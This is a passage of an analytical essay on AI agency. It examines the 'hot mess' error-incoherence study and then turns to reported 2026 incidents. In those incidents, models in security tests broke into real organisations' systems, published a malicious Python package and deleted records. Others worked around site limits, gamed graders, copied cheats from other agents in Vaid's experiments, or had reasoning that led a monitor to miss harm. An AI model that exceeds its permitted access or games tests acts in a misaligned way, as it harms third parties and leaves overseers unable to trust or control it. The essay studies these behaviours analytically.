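The calculation is easiest to follow for coding, where a set of tests checks the model's program. If a model passes a certain test in a share $p$ of its attempts, its error on that test is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Here are three imaginary models on a task with ten tests:

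| What the model does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same three tests every time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails each test in 30% of attempts | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Fails each test in 3% of attempts | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0291 | 0.97 |

The first two models have the same average score but fail in different ways. The third is by far the best and has the highest error-incoherence. For a single test, the variance divided by the error is $p$. So if we pick one of a model's failures on a task at random, the error-incoherence is the chance that another attempt would have passed the same test.

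For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar formula based on the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge from which the team used 5,700 questions. The coding tasks were 500 problems in real software from the SWE-bench benchmark. The team also asked the models about themselves, for example whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The models attempted every question or task at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they made three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples.

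They then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In all these settings, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. This example was chosen because its variance was among the highest.

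Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so the length of the reasoning may not be what matters. A commenter on the main published criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, called the result trivial, arguing that harder questions lead to more mistakes and that mistakes are random. But difficulty doesn't always produce variance. If a coding problem is so hard that a model always fails a particular test, all of its error on that test is bias.

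To control for question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were clearly less consistent. By contrast, when the researchers allowed the models more reasoning on the science questions, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

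The paper's best evidence comes from comparing attempts at the same question, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent. A model may reason for longer because it hasn't settled on an answer. Many questions may also have short arguments for only one or two answers but long arguments for all of them. Attempts that happened to run long would then reach a wider range of answers, whichever model made them.

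### Larger models

The effect of model size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at about the same rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

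The paper also includes a survey by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which gave the "hot mess" idea its name. Four of the fifteen participants together listed 60 machine-learning models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and the last six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. The more intelligent something seemed to the first group of judges, the less coherent it seemed to the second.

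In a third comparison, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer moved step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, and the transformers learned to predict its next step from its current position. They learned from 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. Each transformer then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of actions.

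This experiment comes close to testing Flint's definition. The transformers always chose the most likely next digit, so the same starting point led to the same end, and the variance must come from differences between starting points. A transformer with low bias and high variance stops at points scattered around the lowest point, so it doesn't reach a small set of target states. But the transformers had only one objective to learn and tens of millions of steps to learn it from. They faced no ambiguity like the one between the cheese and the corner in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, so we can't learn from them how often training produces a wrong goal.

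The abstract stresses that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". The critical post calls this selective, because in most of the experiments error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five question groups. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that in two of the three main comparisons incoherence clearly rises with intelligence. But those two are the survey and the small transformers. The third, the only one that used real language models, gave a mixed result, and the team's revised summary calls the relationship inconsistent.

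### Averaging several attempts

Averaging is the simplest way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For example, if an error had a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, averaging 32 attempts would reduce the variance to 0.0066 and the error-incoherence from 0.70 to 0.07.

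An agent acting in the world usually can't average several attempts, because outcomes such as a deleted file and an intact one can't be averaged. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance therefore tends to build up during a long run unless something corrects it. A system can also make corrections within a single attempt. The square-root program corrects its estimate at every step, and a coding agent does something similar when it runs its tests and fixes what failed. If developers get better at building in such corrections, random errors will become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be consistent.

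### From inconsistent errors to safety

In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They consider such accidents harmful too, but think the difference should affect which kinds of safety research take priority.

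Bias can increase even as variance makes up a larger share of the error. If the squared bias doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while the variance rises from 0.1 to 0.6, error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.75 even though consistent errors have become worse. Similarly, on the science questions, both bias and variance were higher where the leading models reasoned for longer, but variance rose more steeply.

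The critical post imagines a very capable model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its error-incoherence would be close to 1, but the critic thinks it might still pursue goals against people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that even so, this would be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would differ between copies and change over time. The point about copies is reasonable, since copies with different goals would find it hard to work together. But it doesn't follow that a single copy would keep changing its goal, because error-incoherence measures differences between separate attempts, not within one.

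In the starvation test, Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent in three of six trials. If we count sparing the other agent as passing, then $p$ is one half, and so is the error-incoherence. This inconsistency across trials did not make the attacks any less lethal. A model that sabotaged its user's work in one run out of a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 0.99, yet it might carry out that sabotage carefully and competently. Replying to the post, one member of the team agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The team had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt are connected.

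Bias, as the paper measures it, probably doesn't have much to do with goals either. A student who always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has misunderstood something, but doesn't want the answer to be wrong. The critical post adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent by this measure. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this. The questions about shutdown and retraining are more relevant to goals, but they record what a model writes about itself, not what it does. When the researchers removed the answer options from these questions, they could only measure how much the answers differed as text, and answers can differ in wording and detail without expressing different goals.

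Another commenter pointed out that the best move in a game is sometimes a random one. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves, so it might look incoherent. This problem affects tests that compare moves, but not the coding tests, which compare results with a target.

The best argument for the team's conclusion also comes from a commenter on the post. Many people who worry about AI expect models to become good at achieving goals in general before they reliably have the right ones. Such a model should fail consistently, like the network that learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. Frequent random failures are therefore some evidence against this expectation. But the evidence is weak, because a different goal would have little chance to show up in exam questions and coding tasks.

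A model could also hide a goal on purpose. According to Sohl-Dickstein, the hidden goal would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about something its developers don't want. The critic replies that such a model would seem friendly while anyone was measuring it. Both could be right, since the bias would appear after release but not during testing.

Hägele and colleagues also write that systems which optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. The critic quotes a reply from Claude Opus 4.5 pointing out that the same holds for systems that write grammatical English, which developers build anyway because training is not a random choice. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said the point was that developers have to work for every interesting property. If so, the argument doesn't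 help decide whether developers will get reliable optimization before or after they get the right goals.

### Coherence within one agent

The people in Sohl-Dickstein's survey judged coherence by several questions, including whether a single fixed utility function explains how something behaves and whether it undermines itself. A commenter on the critical post noted that something can be hard to describe with one utility function without undermining itself. For example, someone can take up acrobatics, mathematics and cooking without any of these hobbies interfering with the others. According to another commenter, Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. The survey may therefore show only that people find it hard to describe capable things in terms of one goal, which is not a reason to think that capable things do less harm.

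Shea requires agents to be coherent, meaning that they do not undermine themselves, and behaviour-based accounts already build in this requirement. Shea adds that the risk of incoherence grows as a system's ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour become more complex, because there are then more ways for one action to defeat the purpose of another. This could help explain the survey's result. But Shea also concludes that engineers who want to build agents will have to give them the means to stay consistent, by design or through training, which is a reason to doubt that the pattern will continue in AI.

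Error-incoherence compares separate attempts at the same exam question, which have no effect on each other. Coherence in Shea's sense concerns goals within one life, such as the two that conflict for Shea's diner at the buffet. On a behaviour-based account, whether a model has a goal can therefore depend on which behaviour one includes. No simple goal predicts what Gemini 2.5 Pro did over all six starvation trials, but "it wants the other agent's energy" might predict its behaviour very well within one of the trials that ended in an attack.

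The single run is often what matters for predicting danger, because one run can be long enough to do harm. A commenter on the critical post found it odd to say that agents become less coherent as they improve, when AI companies compete to build models that can stay on a task for longer. Sohl-Dickstein responds to a similar point that the companies are reducing total error, not trying to change what kind of error remains. This is true, but a model that can work on software for the equivalent of a day or more is already consistent enough within one run to pursue something harmful for just as long.

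### Learning to satisfy the grader

Hägele and colleagues make an exception to their own conclusion. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part of the bias is the difference between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the difference between what the training rewarded and what the designers wanted. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. But in general, better training reduces variance and the first part of the bias, and may leave the second unchanged. Suppose a flawed reward contributes a squared bias of 0.05, and variance is the only other source of error. If the variance falls from 0.45 to 0.01, the model becomes much more accurate, but error-incoherence drops from 0.90 to 0.17, and the flawed reward causes most of the remaining error.

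Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are already learning to game the grading, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of the first lecture: "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursue goals and are in charge the way humans are today, so that a person trying to stop them would have about as much success as one trying to stop the US military.

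Gaming the grader would be a consistent error, but Hägele and colleagues' method could miss it completely. Suppose a coding agent learns to write programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem. If its errors are measured against those same tests, the agent will show no bias and no variance, even though it fails its users in the same way every time.

To detect this, someone would have to check the agent's work by a standard that it didn't learn to satisfy, and the agent would have to behave during the check as it does on any other task. Christiano doubts that we can rely on agents to do so. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

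The two sides agree more than the phrase "hot mess" might suggest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that if capable AI is unlikely to pursue goals nobody trained it for, developers should worry relatively more about goals they train into it by mistake. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

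## Models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The most detailed account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September. It covers four incidents, all in "capture-the-flag" exercises, where a model breaks into a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

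In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package in the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database. Mythos 5 kept writing that this was a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records.

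The other two incidents began when the model lost access to its practice target. In one, an internal research model's target shut down on schedule. The model searched for it, broke into an unrelated system nearby, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work, and it broke into a third party's machine instead.

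In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning described the internet as a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. According to the September assessment, the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly kept working on the task when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned one. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

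Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that in August Meta confirmed a similar incident, which happened after a testing company gave Meta's model internet access by mistake. OpenAI had already disclosed that two of its models breached the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The incidents at all three companies happened during internal evaluations, not customer use.

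Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude ran into a restriction, such as a fee or a limit on its browsing tool, and worked around it instead of stopping. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The harm was minimal, but Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

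### A goal that someone else set

Anthropic did not judge these incidents by criteria of agency, so the verdicts that follow are inferences from the evidence it published.

On the enactive account, none of the models was an agent. The people who wrote the exercises set the norm, which was to find the flag, and no model's existence depended on finding it. The early version of Opus 4.6 even tried repeatedly to end its own session. The models' long unattended runs are some evidence of interactional asymmetry, but so are any coding agent's. More evidence about the incidents wouldn't change this conclusion, and applying the enactive conditions beforehand wouldn't have helped anyone foresee the break-ins.

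Mythos 5 did not need a goal of its own to cause this harm. A check for secret ambitions would have correctly found none, so it would not have prevented the package's release. Anthropic's researchers have also studied a different kind of case, in which they describe a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

Attributing a goal predicts much of what the models did. "It wants the flag" explains why Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 actions and then looked elsewhere. But "it wants the flag, within the exercise" explains the first 1,800 actions equally well. The two descriptions predict different behavior only once the permitted routes run out, just as Langosco and colleagues could tell whether their agent was pursuing the cheese or the corner only after they moved the cheese.

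Anthropic later built a test that separates the two descriptions. In a simulated exercise, a model can get the flag only by going outside the permitted systems, and an automated auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. All four had the same kind of goal, so an observer who knew only the goal could have predicted that a model would persist, but not whether it would stay within the permitted systems.

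Everitt and colleagues' score measures how much of its ability a model uses on its task. It would probably have been high for the models in these incidents, but nobody has calculated it, since that would require separate tests of each skill the exercises need. The score would also be higher for a model that broke into real systems to get the flag than for one that correctly stopped at the test's boundary and didn't get it.

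Anthropic faced a practical version of this problem when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had weak evidence that such tasks made models lazy. The second version was trained without them, and was also trained not to ask unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake, and no longer thinks that they did much to cause laziness. A model that gives up less often is pleasant to work with, but that experience doesn't show what the model will do when it should give up.

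### What the models believed about their surroundings

The evidence about beliefs is much richer. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but didn't do so while working on the task.

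The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged that they might 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

Anthropic also used the tool that turns activations into plain-language descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 points in the transcript, and at 44 of those points the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

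A model's belief is useful as a warning only if it affects what the model does. To test this, the researchers edited the transcripts and let the models continue. When the transcript contained stronger signs that the environment was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of continuations with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of those continuations.

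The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth responded to different things:

| Model | What it said about its target | What stopped it | What usually didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It is simulated | A flat statement that the system was real | Signs that the system was real |
| Internal research model | It is simulated (until it recognised a company) | A sentence placed in its reasoning saying the target was real | The real company's name |
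| Claude Opus 4.7 | It is real, but part of the exercise | A note prohibiting access | A record showing that the company was real |

Opus 4.7 wrote that it was dealing with a real website and real users, so a monitor comparing its stated and hidden beliefs about reality would have found no difference. The model was wrong about whether it had permission to access the site. It engaged with the company's site in about 69% of unedited continuations and 67% when the researchers added the business record. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading pages.

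Reading a model's stated beliefs can even make things worse. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. (Other safeguards, which were switched off for the exercise, would have blocked the model.)

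All of these results come from transcripts in which researchers already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where, and none comes from a reading taken in advance. Nobody has reported how often the same internal signs appear when a model correctly says its surroundings are simulated.

### How consistently they did it

The UK AI Security Institute found related behaviour in its own tests, in which it had deliberately left internet access on. It ran one exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took two. The institute was less reassuring about the models' honesty than Anthropic had been about its four cases, and The Record quotes it as seeing signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors".

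By the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs. If staying in bounds counts as passing, Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence is the share of runs that pass, which is

$$\frac{34}{43} \approx 0.79$$

Most of the error is therefore variance, and by this measure the behaviour looks more like an accident than a settled tendency. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the same model, Mythos 5, went wrong in 82% of runs, which puts the variance share of the error at 0.18, so whether the model counts as consistent depends on the exercise.

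Variation between runs also makes the behaviour easier for a tester to miss. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, a tester who runs the exercise five times has about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To estimate such a rate for Anthropic's own incidents, we would need to know how often the same models attempted the same exercises and stayed within them.

Good behaviour can also be a matter of luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the research model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If whatever kept it going at first persisted, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

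### Getting past obstacles

Under Flint's definition, an optimizing system keeps moving toward a small set of target states after a disturbance. The incidents included several natural disturbances. When the research model's target vanished, it searched for another. Mythos 5 failed to register an account with several email providers but kept trying others until one worked.

Anthropic later replayed the incidents with a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions. Mythos 5 often tried something similar to get around the block, but nothing sophisticated. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to looking around.

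Another experiment measured how strongly a model's recent activity influences what it does next. The researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped its attack in 90% of replays. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. This dependence on recent activity is easier to describe as a trajectory than as a list of beliefs and desires. The experiment doesn't show that the model would return to the attack after stopping, so it doesn't demonstrate an attractor.

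The target state is also uncertain. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 was also inclined to quit. For these two models, the target state may have been any acceptable end to the task, and capturing the flag was the only one available. If so, a working way to quit might have prevented both incidents without any change to the models' values.

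Testing the models against this criterion before release could have given some warning. Anthropic has since tried its models on ordinary software tasks that they can't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated enclosure. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 48% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But Sonnet 4.6, which was not involved in any of the four incidents, had the highest rate, 70%. The simulated flag exercise singles out Mythos 5 but misses Opus 4.7, which did harm in only 22% of runs, about the same as models that were not involved in the incidents.

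Anthropic designed both tests after the incidents. It had never before tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Both tests are simulations, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying so. How they would act if they mistook a real system for a simulation remains unknown.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

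In each of Anthropic's four incidents, the models worked alone. In the OpenAI case, the models used an internal message board to help each other. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the checker. The platform automatically saved the fake proofs in a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good examples.

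It is hard to tell from such cases whether contact with other agents made the agents cheat. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that OpenAI's agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Anthropic's simulation of the incident also included a message board with notes from other agents. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

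Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, avoided this problem by controlling what agents saw. Vaid gave them programming problems that each included a wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

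Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their submissions. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Among agents with no teammate to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence explaining how acceptance worked, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't given the sentence.

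An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the label works as permission, but also that the record shows an agent a method it might not have thought of. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

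These figures are enough for a rough dynamical model. Let $x_t$ be the share of ordinary agents that cheat in round $t$. A quarter of all agents are planted honest ones, so a randomly chosen neighbour is cheating with probability $0.75x_t$, and

$$x_{t+1} = 0.02 + 0.42\left[1 - (1 - 0.75x_t)^6\right]$$

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of six neighbours cheated. Starting from 11%, the model gives 19%, 27% and 33%, close to the 30% that Vaid observed, and it settles at about 39%. This isn't an independent prediction, because the 44% and 2% come from the same experiment, and the model doesn't account for neighbours often sharing neighbours. But it shows why testing agents one at a time can mislead, since an agent that cheats 2% of the time looks nearly safe, while a network of such agents moves toward an attractor where almost two in five cheat.

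While cheating is rare, each cheater has on average 4.5 ordinary neighbours and raises each one's chance of cheating by 42 percentage points, so it produces about 1.9 more cheaters in the next round. If seeing a cheat raised that chance by less than about 22 points, each cheater would produce fewer than one more, and cheating would not spread widely. The spread therefore depends mostly on how an agent responds to a cheat, which researchers can measure without a network. In many of Vaid's experiments, a single live agent read a record that the researchers had prepared. A test of one agent would catch the danger if it showed that agent a colleague's work.

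The model also has clear limits. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid's other experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, so it is uncertain how far the rates apply to other work. Cheating carried over between tasks mostly within a single conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

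Nothing in these networks suggests that the group has a goal. Each agent is trying to get its own code accepted, and the cheating spreads more through copying than through coordination. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* counts a group as one agent if its joint actions can be predicted by treating them as rational, but here they can already be predicted from the rates at which individuals copy each other. OpenAI's models, which exchanged help, might be a better candidate, but deciding that would require knowing whether they divided up the work or only read each other's tips.

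Treating the network as a dynamical system also suggests where to intervene. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. Timing mattered in the small teams. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already recorded as accepted.
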